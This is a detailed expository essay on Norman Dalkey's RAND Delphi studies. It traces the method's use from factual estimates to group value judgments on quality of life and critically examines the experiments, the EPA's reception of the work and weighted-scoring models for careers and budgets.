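# Norman Dalkey's Delphi Studies of Quality of Life and Value Judgments

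## From factual estimates to values at RAND, 1967–1969

Delphi is a procedure for getting a single answer from a group without face-to-face discussion. Each participant answers a questionnaire privately. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, and the participants answer again, revising if they wish. Norman Dalkey (born 1915) and Olaf Helmer developed the procedure at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its work for the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, their first published account, appeared in 1963 and described the aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. One early exercise concerned strategic bombing. Companies later used Delphi mainly to forecast when new technologies would arrive.

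From 1968 to 1975, Dalkey and several colleagues moved beyond factual questions and asked groups what makes a life good and how much each part of it matters. Their best-known publication on the subject is the book *Studies in the Quality of Life* (1972), which Dalkey wrote with Daniel Rourke, Ralph Lewis and David Snyder. This was a demanding use of the method because the researchers could not check a group's judgment of the importance of friendship relative to money in an almanac, as they could an estimate of how many telephones Africa had in 1965.

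### The advice problem

Dalkey thought that policy analysts dealt badly with whatever they could not measure. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), a RAND memorandum, he wrote that analysts usually worked through the parts of a problem that had good data and tested models, then left the "intangibles" to a last step called interpretation of results, or sometimes to the decision-maker. He said that people then used words like "judgment" and "wisdom" without explaining them or having standards for them.

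Dalkey replied by sorting assertions by the evidence behind them. He called well-confirmed assertions knowledge, those with little or no support speculation, and everything in between opinion. He suspected that "wisdom" was mostly a flattering name for opinion. He also made the usual distinction between factual statements and value judgments, which concern what is good or important. He left open whether the two differ deeply in concept, but he found the difference very large in practice because value judgments tend to be vaguer and to have less evidence behind them.

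A decision-maker who consults several equally competent people on a matter of opinion is likely to get several different answers. In a talk two years earlier, Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, described how what he called the "Advice Community" of consultants and in-house experts coped with this. The decision-maker either picked one adviser, which is risky where evidence is thin, or convened a committee. Psychologists had by then documented what goes wrong in committees, and Dalkey designed each of Delphi's three features against one of the faults they had found:

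- **Anonymous response.** The person who talks most tends to sway a meeting, and talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Private questionnaires take that advantage away.
- **Iteration with controlled feedback.** Much of what people say in meetings serves their own interests or the group's, and has no bearing on the problem. Dalkey called this "noise". In a Delphi exercise the participants see only the organisers' summary of the previous round, often a median and a range.
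- **Statistical group response.** Meetings press their members to conform. Delphi's organisers define the group's answer as an aggregate, usually the median, of the members' final answers, so nobody has to give way and every opinion counts towards the result.

In an invented example, five people estimate how many lighthouses stand on a coast. The organisers know that the true number is 400, but the participants do not.

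| Participant | Round one | Round two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 180 |
| B | 150 | 250 |
| C | 200 | 200 |
| D | 500 | 500 |
| E | 1,000 | 600 |
| **Median** | **200** | **250** |

After round one the organisers report a median of 200 and quartiles of 150 and 500. A and E move towards the median, and B moves past it. The standard deviation of the answers falls by about half, from 335 to 171, a narrowing that Delphi researchers call convergence. The median's error falls by only a quarter, from 200 to 150, and only because B crossed the median. If everyone who moved had gone exactly halfway to 200, the answers would still have converged, but the median's error would have stayed at 200.

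If a question has a true answer, the median of a group's answers is always at least as close to it as half the group. If the true value T lies above the median M, then at least half of the answers lie at or below M, and each of those is at least as far from T as M is. The same reasoning works in the other direction if T lies below M. The median usually does better than this, since the truth usually falls within the range of answers. Dalkey called this a very weak statement, but it gives some reason to prefer the median to the answer of a member picked at random when the organisers cannot tell who knows most.

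### The 1968 experiments

Dalkey guessed that by 1969 well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned, but hardly anyone had checked whether the procedure worked. His team at RAND had begun testing it in the spring of 1968. They paid graduate and upper-level undergraduate students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to answer questions such as how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. A standard session had twenty questions, and between rounds the team gave the students the median and quartiles of their answers. Dalkey's counts differ slightly. His summary lists ten experiments and about 350 questions, while his chapter on the design lists eleven and about 300.

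The team chose almanac questions for two reasons. The students did not know the answers and had to reason from related things they did know, which is roughly what an expert does with a matter of opinion. The experimenters could look the answers up, which they needed to do to tell learning from conformity, because a group can converge on a wrong number. Without known answers, they could have observed only that opinions converge. Dalkey (1968) had already reported this in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, finding that the spread of answers typically shrinks from round to round, mostly between the first and the second.

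Delphi did modestly well on the main test. Between rounds one and two, the group median moved closer to the truth on 89 of 220 questions, stayed the same on 80 and moved further away on 51. It improved in about 64 percent of the cases where it changed, and none of the eleven groups had more losses than gains. Dalkey admitted that the improvement was small.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the feedback, since reconsidering alone might do as well. In an earlier RAND exercise, which Dalkey described in 1967, a control group that reconsidered its answers without feedback ended up as accurate as the group that saw the summary. But in the newer tests, two groups that reconsidered without feedback showed no net gain. One had 9 medians better and 9 worse, and the other had 4 better and 7 worse. A group with feedback had 8 better and 5 worse. These differences amount to only a few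 questions in twenty, so they suggest that feedback helped but don't prove it.

The comparison with face-to-face meetings was also less decisive than Delphi's reputation might suggest. In the summer of 1967 Dalkey divided ten graduate students into two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. The discussions followed a strict format, with a leader chosen by lot and a list of everything relevant the group knew. Dalkey expected these structured discussions to be more accurate than the questionnaires. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion group's consensus was more accurate on the other 7. That split alone is not statistically significant, though an analysis of ranked scores did favour the questionnaires.

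In another test, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the feedback, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before giving a final answer. Feedback improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. The discussion that followed improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. Dalkey also cited a 1966 dissertation by Robert Campbell in which Delphi groups forecast economic indices more accurately than other groups in 13 cases and less accurately in 2. When Campbell's Delphi groups then met, most of the forecasts they discussed got worse. But discussion mostly helped the groups that had worked informally from the start. The three studies provide fairly good evidence that discussion has no advantage over taking a median. Dalkey's stronger claim, that discussion more often than not makes estimates worse, needed more data, and he asked for further experiments.

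### Agreement and error

Dalkey tested whether a group that agrees closely is more likely to be right. He measured error as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the group's median and the true answer, so an error of 0.69 means the median was off by a factor of two. Across individual questions, the correlation between the spread of answers and the error was only 0.26. But when he averaged the errors of questions with a similar spread, the points fell close to a straight line through the origin, meaning that average error was roughly proportional to spread. The errors were also larger than chance would produce if answers scattered around the truth, which means that members of a group tended to be wrong in the same direction.

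Participants' ratings of their own competence or confidence, averaged over the group, also helped indicate how accurate its answer was. Among the questions on which groups rated themselves highest, the average error was 0.139 (a median off by about 15 percent) where the spread of answers was narrowest, and 0.966 (off by a factor of about 2.6) where the standard deviation was between 1 and 1.5. Dalkey was excited by this because organisers might be able to estimate how far to trust a group's answer without knowing the right one. The estimate still depends on earlier calibration using questions with known answers.

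All this held for the agreement that people brought to round one, but agreement produced by the procedure itself was a weaker sign of accuracy. For a given spread, errors were larger on round two than on round one, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. He pictured two forces acting on each participant, one pulling towards the group's median and the other towards the true answer. The data showed both, but the pull towards the median was much stronger.

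Part of the improvement had a mechanical explanation. People who kept their first answer, whom Dalkey called "holdouts", were on the whole more accurate than those who changed. As the others moved towards the middle of the group, they pulled the group's average towards the holdouts and so, usually, towards the truth. Applied Delphi studies commonly asked participants to write down reasons for outlying answers and then circulated those reasons, but in the experiments this had no measurable effect on accuracy.

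It is uncertain how far results from students answering almanac questions carry over to experts and policy. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) found a stronger link between spread and accuracy for short-range predictions than for almanac questions, which is encouraging. *Delphi* (1991), a review article in *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, objected that laboratory studies differ in important ways from Delphi as its inventors conceived it, for instance in how much the panellists know. Both points concern factual questions, and applying the results to value judgments is a larger step.

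### The step to values

Dalkey's 1968 RAND paper, *Quality of Life*, surveyed research on what makes up individuals' quality of life and proposed a project to define the term more sharply. Some organisations were already using Delphi to list and weight their objectives, for example by having each participant divide 100 points among the items. In a short chapter near the end of *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey granted that this was workable, in that people would supply lists and weights and accept the group's average. He treated whether the results were valid, in the sense of being correct, as a separate question. The prevailing opinion, he wrote, was that there is no clear sense in which a value judgment can be true or accurate.

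Dalkey justified going ahead by pointing to how people behave when they make such judgments. Policy-makers who draw up a large company's objectives would hardly accept that any other list would have been just as good. They therefore presume that their list is in some sense correct. Without that presumption the exercise looks pointless, and Dalkey conceded that it might be. But if there is a correct answer that the group is trying to estimate, and that answer is a number, such as the weight of an objective, then the argument for the median applies again. The group's median weight is at least as close to the correct one as the weights that half its members gave.

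The company example does not fully support Dalkey's assumption. The executives need only believe that some lists are worse than theirs, which could be true even if many lists were equally good and there were no fact about whether an objective deserves 20 points or 25. But Dalkey did not treat his assumption as established, and he drew three consequences from it that experiments could test.

If there is something to estimate, individual judgments should not be capricious. Dalkey proposed checking this by looking at the distribution of answers across the group, because people who are asked twice remember their first answer. A flat or U-shaped distribution would count against the assumption. Answers should also converge when participants see the group's summary, as they do on factual questions. The results should be reliable, meaning two similar groups should arrive at similar judgments and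 move in the same direction between rounds. *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments* (Dalkey and Rourke, 1971) reported the first full test.

Convergence is the weakest of these checks. If the median pulls estimates more strongly than the truth does on questions about telephones, as it did in Dalkey's data, people may well move towards the median on a question with no true answer. A judgment can still fail this check. Dalkey mentioned some evidence that people converge very little when they are only saying how they personally feel about something. Convergence may therefore show that participants *treat* a question as having an answer beyond their own taste, but it does not show that the answer exists. Reliability has a similar limit, since two groups of students from one campus may agree because they grew up with the same ideas.

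Dalkey soon brought these arguments to readers outside RAND in two articles in the journal *Futures*. *An experimental study of group opinion* (1969) covered the factual experiments, and "Analyses from a Group Opinion Study" (December 1969) returned to the question of values.

While Dalkey was asking whether his procedure would work for values, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who also wrote a paper on "Delphi and Values", asked what "quality of life" would have to mean before anyone could judge social policies by it. His *On Quality of Life and the Pursuit of Happiness* (Rescher 1969) separated excellence from happiness, and within happiness it separated what people in general want from individual needs and from passing moods. He thought social programmes should be judged by the requisites of happiness on which people agree. Policy can't provide some of these, such as good relations with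 other people, but the state can do something about a limited number of others, including health, education, political freedom, equality and privacy.

This approach gives a Delphi panel a more manageable task than Dalkey's did. Whether most people regard health as a requisite of happiness is a factual question, and a survey can answer it without anyone having to assume that health has a correct weight. But a list of agreed requisites records what people believe about happiness, and they may be mistaken. Rescher warned that a society in which many people have what most regard as the basic requisites of happiness may still fail to be altogether happy.

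## Testing group value judgments, 1971–1972

Dalkey and Rourke studied two subjects, higher education and the quality of life, with two groups of UCLA students. The students listed what they considered important to each subject and rated the items, which the researchers called value categories. Dalkey and Rourke then ran the three checks that Dalkey had proposed in 1969, and all three favored Delphi. They concluded that the procedure is appropriate for values as well as facts.

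### What the students listed

Quality of life here meant a person's own sense of well-being, satisfaction or happiness. Hornback, Guttman and colleagues quoted this definition in *Studies in Environment* (1973), a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and named five of the experiment's categories: peace of mind, novelty, privacy, egoism and love. By contrast, the President's Commission on National Goals, Dalkey's main example of "armchair" analysis, had come up with areas like racial equality, education, economic growth and agriculture.

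A good reason to let participants write the list is that the statements in a questionnaire inevitably reflect the attitudes and biases of whoever wrote them. Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff make this point in their commentary in *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975), a collection they edited. T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer had met the problem in a 1964 RAND forecasting study and dealt with it by starting from a blank questionnaire.

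Freely written lists overlap, and the way an organiser groups the items affects how much each one seems to matter. Suppose a student has 100 points to divide and gives 20 to "love". If the list had "romance", "friendship" and "family" instead, the same student might give each of them 12, or 36 in all, without changing any opinion. Ratings without a fixed total avoid the worst of this, but something that appears under three names still counts three times in any overall score. Hornback and colleagues, for example, judged a list by a committee in Raleigh, North Carolina, to be comprehensive but redundant and internally contradictory.

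Short labels such as "egoism" and "novelty" are also a problem because two people who rate "egoism" differently may only disagree about what the word means. Linstone and Turoff describe a study of a Delphi forecasting exercise on computer applications, in which J. R. Salancik and two colleagues compared the length of the statements with how far the participants agreed. Agreement was highest for statements of 20 to 25 words and lower for shorter and longer ones. If value categories work the same way, part of the spread in the students' ratings came from differences in how they understood the labels.

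### The shape of the distributions

The ratings generally formed single-peaked, roughly bell-shaped distributions. Dalkey had said beforehand that flat or U-shaped distributions would count against him. A distribution would have been flat if students had picked numbers more or less at random, and U-shaped if the question had divided them into those who cared intensely and those who didn't care at all.

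The ratings resemble factual estimates less closely than it sounds, though. Linstone and Turoff report that Dalkey's first-round answers to almanac questions, once put on a common scale, closely fitted a lognormal distribution. J. P. Martino found the same for forecasts of when 1,500 events would happen. A lognormal distribution has a single peak and a long right tail, and the logarithms of its values form a bell curve. It suits guesses that are wrong by some factor. If the true value is 400 and two people are off by a factor of ten in opposite directions, they will answer 40 and 4,000, and the second answer is much further from 400. Ratings on a scale with a fixed maximum can't have such a long right tail.

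A distribution with a single peak can also contain two groups with different views. If half the students' ratings centre on 4 and the other half's on 6, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each half, the combined distribution has one peak, at 5. The median is also 5, a rating typical of neither group. In general, two equally large bell curves with the same standard deviation combine into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

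Ratings can also cluster around a peak when there is no correct answer. If someone asked a hundred people how sweet they like their coffee, most would probably choose something moderate, even though there is no true sweetness to estimate. The result does count against Dalkey's main worry, that value ratings are capricious, but it doesn't show whether the ratings are estimates or reflect a widely shared taste.

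### Agreement between groups and between methods

The second finding was that the ratings correlated highly between different groups and between different rating methods. The correlation between two groups is high when both rate the same categories above their own averages. It does not depend on the overall level of the ratings, so ratings of 9, 6 and 4 in one group correlate perfectly with ratings of 7, 4 and 2 in another.

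High agreement between groups is compatible with a lot of disagreement between people. Let *r* be the average correlation between any two students' ratings, and let each group have *n* members drawn from the same population. If the students' ratings vary equally, the expected correlation between the two groups' average ratings is roughly

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* = 0.2, meaning that two students picked at random agree only slightly, the averages of two groups of 5 would correlate at 0.56, and those of two groups of 20 at 0.83. (These numbers are illustrative, not Dalkey and Rourke's.) Averaging removes individual differences and keeps whatever the students have in common, however little. A group can therefore give a stable answer about what matters in life, but that answer may describe a particular student badly.

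If *r* were zero, *R* would be zero too, whatever the size of the groups. A high correlation therefore shows that the students had something in common, but this could reflect insight into what makes a life good or the shared background of students at one university. Comparing Californian students with, say, retired farmers would have distinguished these explanations better, though not completely, since the groups might judge differently because their circumstances differ.

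The agreement between rating methods also answers the concern that the result depends on how the organisers put the question. Linstone and Turoff summarise a later experiment that supports Dalkey and Rourke. M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer used Delphi to draw up goals for urban planning, and had participants judge the goals' importance by ranking them, rating them on a scale, and comparing them two at a time. All three methods gave essentially the same scale of importance, and participants found the rating scale the most comfortable to use. A planner can therefore choose the easiest method with little risk of getting a different result.

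Frank Andrews, who worked on social indicators at the Institute for Social Research in Ann Arbor, Michigan, suggested to Hornback and colleagues that ratings of importance and ratings of satisfaction may measure the same thing. His group's data cast some doubt on whether people can separate the two, but the results were not yet conclusive. If Andrews was right, a student who rates privacy as very important may partly be reporting how satisfied they are with their own privacy. Different methods of asking about importance would still agree with each other, because they would all share this error. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that importance ratings correlate less with satisfaction ratings than with one another.

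Agreement between groups is also poor evidence of whether values change over time. Hornback and colleagues thought values too fleeting to build a measure on, citing the owner of a new Buick who soon "needs" a Cadillac. They added that people want wilderness and isolation but also a shop down the block. The Buick example works better against lists of possessions than against a category like love, which people probably don't stop valuing once they have it. Still, settling the matter would require asking the same students again after a year or two.

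### Convergence and the choice of factual questions

For the third check, Dalkey and Rourke counted how many answers changed between rounds and measured convergence as the reduction in standard deviation. Both figures were comparable to those for factual judgments.

How much this shows depends on which factual judgments the value judgments are comparable to. Dalkey and Rourke went ahead, but acknowledged a difficulty. Groups perform very differently on different types of factual question, and earlier studies had left it unclear whether any set of them was a suitable benchmark for values.

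Whether value judgments seem to converge less than factual ones depends on which factual questions they are compared with. Suppose, hypothetically, that answers converged by 10 percent on one type of factual question and 60 percent on another, and that value judgments converged by 30 percent. The value judgments would look typical if all the factual questions were pooled, but they would have converged only half as much as answers to the second type. Real factual questions also vary. According to Linstone and Turoff, Martino analysed more than forty Delphi forecasts and found that answers spread out more the further in the future the event lay. He found no consistent relation between one panel and another, or within a panel when the events were unrelated. In the same year, Dalkey and Brown worked on the related question of whether results from almanac questions would carry over to cases where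 nobody yet knows the answer. They gave short-range predictions to eight groups of about twenty upper-level students and graduates, and on the whole Delphi did at least as well with the predictions. The need for an experiment to connect two kinds of factual question suggests that extending the results to value judgments was much less secure.

The measure also makes the comparison difficult. In the earlier lighthouse example, the standard deviation fell from 335 to 171 between rounds. Participant E's change from 1,000 to 600 would have accounted for about four-fifths of that fall by itself, lowering the standard deviation to 201. Much of the convergence on open-ended numerical questions can therefore come from one person giving up a wild guess. Nobody can be that far out on a scale from 1 to 10, so the same percentage fall would require more people to change their answers, or larger changes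 relative to the scale. Taking logarithms of the factual answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

People may also have different reasons for moving towards the median. Someone who has guessed 1,000 lighthouses and learns that the median is 200 has received evidence, since the others may know the coast better. A student who rates privacy at 9 has less clearly learned anything from a median of 6. If the student took the question to be about what matters to people in general, the other ratings are evidence, and moving towards them is sensible. If the student took it to be about what matters to him or her, the other ratings are mostly irrelevant, and moving towards them looks like deference. The results for higher education may be easier to interpret in this respect, because a university serves many people and a student can reasonably ask what the others want from it.

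Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer also found that participants shifted their answers after seeing the whole group's scores, "at least temporarily". A rating taken minutes after the feedback can't show whether people would still hold the revised view a month later, which a planner who wants their considered judgment would want to know.

### From resemblance to appropriateness

Dalkey and Rourke argued by analogy. Delphi was already used for factual estimates, and value judgments resembled factual estimates in the respects they measured, so they concluded that Delphi was appropriate for value judgments too. But none of these similarities was the reason Dalkey had recommended Delphi for factual questions. He had recommended it because the group's median moved towards the known answers more often than away from them. His own data also showed that groups converge too much. Delphi drew people together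 on values as well, so it may have had the same fault there, along with its strengths.

Dalkey and Brown asked participants 40 questions that called for short-range predictions. Neither the participants nor the researchers could look up the answers at the time, but satisfactory answers to 32 of the questions became available soon enough to score them. Value judgments cannot be scored this way, because no later event will show that privacy, for example, deserved a 7.

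Other ways of improving a group's answer also depend on scoring. Linstone and Turoff describe an experiment in which Dalkey, Bernice Brown and S. Cochran asked 282 university students almanac questions and had them rate their own knowledge. Using only the answers of students who rated themselves more knowledgeable improved accuracy somewhat more than feedback did. With values, an organiser could select self-described experts on the good life, but couldn't check whether their ratings were any better. Some philosophers would say that experience or reflection makes certain people better judges. They may be right, but showing this would take an argument about what a good judge is, which correlations between groups of students don't provide.

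The reliability tests still served a purpose. In the standard theory of measurement, the correlation between a measure and the thing it is meant to measure can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If two groups' ratings had correlated at only 0.04, the maximum would have been 0.2, and there would have been little reason to go on. The correlation of 0.83 puts the maximum at 0.91. This leaves room for the ratings to be valid but doesn't show that they are, since their actual correlation with what they were meant to measure could still be zero.

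The experiment supports the conclusion well if "appropriate" means that a group of students can produce a list of values and rate it consistently across groups and methods, without the procedure breaking down. That result was encouraging for organisations that already asked panels to weight their objectives. But the experiment offers hardly any support if "appropriate" means that the group's ratings are closer to the correct ones than a typical member's are. A set of correct weights would have led to single peaks, high correlations and convergence, but so would a common upbringing combined with a readiness to go along with the group, so these results don't favour either explanation.

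### The book and its first readers in government

*Studies in the Quality of Life: Delphi and Decision-Making*, a 161-page book, was published in 1972 by Lexington Books in Massachusetts. EconBiz, a library search portal for economics literature, lists Dalkey first. A two-page review in the *British Journal of Psychology*, also titled *Studies in the Quality of Life* (1973), credits Dalkey, Rourke and Lewis but omits Snyder.

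In August 1972 the EPA sponsored a three-day symposium in Warrenton, Virginia, on the quality of life as a tool for decision-makers, and its book of readings included a paper by Dalkey. Hornback and his co-authors belonged to a team of EPA summer fellows assigned to find a way to measure the quality of life. They compared lists of factors by ten authors and put Dalkey and Rourke's at the subjective extreme and Flax's at the other. Flax attached a statistic to each of thirteen categories and measured "community concern" by donations per head to the United Fund, a charity.

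The team objected that Dalkey and Rourke's definition took the psychological welfare of an individual as the model for a whole society. They also argued that peace of mind, love and the rest are products of the quality of life rather than factors in it. Policy-makers can't control them directly, and the causal links between a policy and somebody's peace of mind are complicated and largely unknown.

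The second complaint is a fair warning to anyone who hoped to run a department from the students' list, but it goes too far on privacy, which Rescher had counted among the things the state can do something about. It is also wrong about the list's purpose. An official who can control bus fares and air quality still needs some idea of what they are good for, which a list confined to what officials control can't provide. The team left love, fear and ambition out of its own definition but granted that such things were "undoubtedly relevant".

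What the team proposed instead is interesting because it included a check from outside the ratings, which Dalkey and Rourke's experiment lacked. For each factor, such as air quality, researchers would record an objective measure and each person's satisfaction, both on scales from one to ten. They would weight the two by importance, average them over the population to get *O* and *S*, and calculate the correlation *r* between the objective measure and satisfaction. In its simplest form, the factor's score is

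*F* = *r* × (*O* + *S*) / 2.

If *O* is 6 and *S* is 4, the score is 3 when *r* is 0.6 and 1 when *r* is 0.2. The team treated *r* as an indication of whether the measurements were valid. A factor would drop out of the index if satisfaction with it was unrelated to actual conditions.

This is an odd kind of validity, because if everyone in a town breathes equally clean air, the objective measure doesn't vary, it can't meaningfully correlate with satisfaction, and the clean air can't add to the town's score on the index. People can also get used to bad conditions. The team called its formula crude and offered it as a guide for future research. It also warned that it would be unreasonable to govern people by their satisfaction with air that will kill them. Even a high *r* would show only that people notice the state of the air. How much clean air should count against privacy or love would still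 depend on the importance weights, which would again come largely from asking people.

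## Using value ratings to explain choices and well-being, 1970–1975

People's choices are another outside check on their ratings of importance. If a student rates free time far above income but picks a job with long hours and a high salary, either the ratings misrepresented the student's priorities or something not on the list decided the choice. Dalkey, Lewis and Snyder connected ratings with choices in *Measurement and Analysis of the Quality of Life*, a RAND memorandum of August 1970 for the US Department of Transportation. Participants rated potential careers against a set of personal objectives. The memorandum also applied the approach to transport choices, and its subtitle describes both applications as "exploratory illustrations".

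The memorandum's opening helps explain why a transport department would be interested in careers. It observed that the future of transport, and its effect on a region, depends partly on programmes for housing, education, health and welfare. Minutes of travel saved can't be compared directly with patients treated at a clinic. But if officials could estimate how much a bus line and a clinic each contribute to people's security or privacy, and knew how much security and privacy matter, they could put the two on one scale. The ratings of importance were meant to show how much such qualities matter.

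### Scoring an option

Ratings like these suggest a simple model. Let *w* be the weight of an objective and *x* an option's rating on it. The option's score is the sum, over all the objectives, of weight times rating:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ.

In an invented example, a student is choosing between law and teaching and cares about three objectives. The ratings run from 0 to 10 and the weights add up to 1.

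| | Income | Free time | Usefulness to others | Score with student's weights | Score with group's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| Group's average weights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | |
| Law | 9 | 3 | 5 | **6.6** | **5.6** |
| Teaching | 4 | 7 | 8 | **5.8** | **6.5** |

With the student's own weights, law scores 4.5 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 6.6 and wins. With the group's weights, teaching wins, although nobody has changed their mind about what either career is like. A small change in the student's own weights would also reverse the result. If the student had given income a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5 and divided the rest in the same proportions, teaching would have won by 6.16 to 6.12. People who divide 100 points among their objectives probably can't tell 40 from 50 with much confidence.

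The model assumes that enough of one thing can always make up for a lack of another. A high enough salary would compensate for having no free time at all, which many people would reject. The weights must also fit the rating scales, so people need to know the range of incomes being compared before they can say how important income is. Suppose two jobs pay $10,000 and $11,000, and an organiser sets the income scale so that the lower salary rates 0 and the higher one rates 10. A student who gave income a weight of 0.5, thinking of the difference between poverty and comfort, would then be giving the second job five extra points for $1,000 more in salary.

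### Predicting one person's choice from everyone's ratings

Dalkey later summarised the career results in *Group Judgment Technology*, an undated research proposal from about 1972 for a project he led with Gerald Shure. He reported that group ratings on objectives were "more reliable predictors of individual choice" than individual ratings were. The proposal gives no figures for this and says that nobody had yet done careful experiments to find out where the procedure is appropriate.

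The result is surprising if it means other people's priorities describe a student's choice better than the student's own stated priorities do. In the example above, teaching would be the safer prediction, even though the student's answers point to law.

Averaging can explain how this might happen. Suppose a student's stated weight for an objective is

*s* = *g* + *d* + *e*,

where *g* is the average true weight in the group, *d* is how far this student really differs from that average, and *e* is the error in stating it, perhaps because of a hurried answer or a misread label. An organiser who relies on the student's own answer is typically wrong by the standard deviation of *e*. An organiser who uses the average of a large group gets rid of most of the random error, but ignores *d*. The group's average therefore predicts better whenever people misreport their priorities by more than they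 differ in them.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the real differences have a standard deviation of 1, the student's own answer is typically off by 2 points and the group's average by only 1. If the real differences had a standard deviation of 3, the group's average would typically be off by 3, and the student's own answer would be the better guide. On this explanation, Dalkey's finding means that people are poor at reporting their weights, that they have much the same weights, or some of both.

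Even in the case that favours the group, combining one-fifth of the student's answer with four-fifths of the group's average gives a slightly better prediction than the average alone. If the errors and the real differences are independent, the combination is typically off by 0.89. It does better because the student's answer contains information that averaging discards. As with the almanac questions, averaging also leaves in any error that most people share, such as overstating how much they care about being useful because it sounds better than caring about money.

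The same result can arise for less interesting reasons. Suppose 80 out of 100 students want to be doctors. A group score that ranks medicine first will be right about 80 of them, while a calculation from each student's own noisy ratings might be right about 70. The group ratings would be more accurate because one career is popular, and they would be wrong about every student who made an unusual choice, presumably the students a careers adviser would be most interested in. A more informative test would be whether the ratings can distinguish future doctors from future lawyers. A single set of group ratings can't do this unless the calculation also includes something else about the students.

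The phrase "group ratings on objectives" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the weights, as assumed so far, or to the group's ratings of how well each career serves each objective. How much free time lawyers have, for example, is a factual matter, and students may be badly informed about it. Pooling their estimates could improve the prediction for the same reason it improved estimates of almanac facts, even if the group knew nothing special about values. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by calculating four predictions for each student, pairing the student's or the group's weights with the student's or the group's career ratings. If replacing only the career ratings produced the gain, it would be due to better factual estimates of the careers.

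Even if the group's weights did predict choices better, they would not show what a student ought to choose. People sometimes choose careers they come to regret, and weights that predict those choices well also reproduce the mistake. A student who goes into law has not made an error just because the group's weights pointed to teaching. Following the students for ten years and asking how satisfied they were would be a more relevant test, though it would still assume that satisfaction is the purpose of a career.

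A successful prediction does give some evidence for a more modest claim, that importance ratings are connected with what people choose. Without that connection, the ratings would be hard to defend even as descriptions of what people want. This evidence goes beyond Dalkey and Rourke's reliability checks, which compared ratings only with other ratings. But it does not justify the proposal's general statement that most of the desirable formal properties of group judgment "carry over to value judgments", particularly as the proposal cites only Dalkey and Rourke's experiment.

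### From careers to budgets

Dalkey wanted to build similar calculations into government decisions. He thought the usual Delphi forecasts of new technologies had mostly been of peripheral interest to decision-makers, and that the successful studies had started from a decision. For example, Corning Glass had used Delphi to select development projects, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had run a large allocation exercise in which participants rated a set of objectives.

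The proposal's main example was dividing a research budget among scientific fields. A panel would list research objectives, rate their relative importance, and identify the main factors that make research productive. The organisers would record how existing projects stood on those factors. The panel would then rate a sample of the projects for their contribution to each objective and, separately, for their overall scientific value. The organisers would test whether a linear model could predict the contributions from the factors. In a second phase, the panel would draw up alternative budgets and judge how each would affect the factors, and the model would predict the resulting effects on the objectives.

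As a useful control, each panellist would also judge directly how each budget would affect each objective, so the organisers could compare the calculated effects with the panel's unaided opinion. But the proposal also had the panellists revise their judgments after seeing the linear model's results. If they did so before the comparison, some of the agreement could come from panellists deferring to the model, much as participants in the factual experiments moved towards the median. Recording the direct judgments before the panellists saw the model's results would avoid this.

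Dalkey also questioned whether it helps to divide a decision into so many parts. Organisers tended to "unpack" problems in great detail and collect a judgment on every element, and he knew of no good experimental evidence that this was the most accurate or efficient way to use a panel. A weighted sum also unpacks a decision. People can examine and correct each part, but each part adds its own error. With the student's weights from the career example, if each rating is typically off by 2 points, the score is typically off by about 1.2 points when the errors are independent, and by 2 when they all go in the same direction.

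Dalkey's limited evidence suggested that the spread of answers and the participants' self-ratings, his two indicators of accuracy for single questions, did not combine by the normal statistical rules. He proposed that groups answer the same questions twice, once directly and once by estimating the relevant factors and computing the answer from them. This would work well for factual questions, but less well for the overall value of a research project, which nobody can look up.

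According to the proposal, there were few studies of how useful group judgments were for real decisions on highly uncertain questions, and most of the available information was decision-makers' impressions of whether the Delphi studies in their own organisations had been "useful".

### Stated weights and weights inferred from answers

Researchers can also estimate what matters to people without asking them about importance. They ask each person to rate parts of life, such as health and friendships, and then life as a whole. A regression finds the weights that best predict the overall rating from the others. If a one-point rise in satisfaction with friendships goes with a 0.3-point rise in satisfaction with life, other things being equal, friendships get a weight of 0.3. In "A Delphi Study of Factors Affecting the Quality of Life", his chapter in Linstone and Turoff's 1975 collection, Dalkey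 compared such weights with the ones people stated.

Regression weights can differ from people's stated priorities even if everyone reports those priorities perfectly, so a disagreement between the two need not mean that people are deceiving themselves. Suppose satisfaction with life is 0.6 times satisfaction with health plus 0.4 times satisfaction with money. In a population where nearly everyone is healthy, health satisfaction might have a standard deviation of 0.5 and money satisfaction one of 2. If the two are unrelated, money accounts for 88 percent of the variation in life satisfaction and health for only 12 percent. A researcher who ranked them by the variation they explain would conclude that money matters far more, although for every person in the population, one point of health satisfaction adds as much to life satisfaction as one and a half points of money satisfaction.

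The effects of related parts of life are also hard to separate. People who feel loved probably also tend to have peace of mind, so a regression gives little basis for estimating how much each contributes to well-being, and a slightly different sample could reverse their order. Factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, can make the results steadier by treating such items as one, but a planner then can't tell whether love or peace of mind is responsible. Moods are a problem for both techniques, since a cheerful person may rate everything highly, including life as a whole, even if none of the parts caused the cheerfulness.

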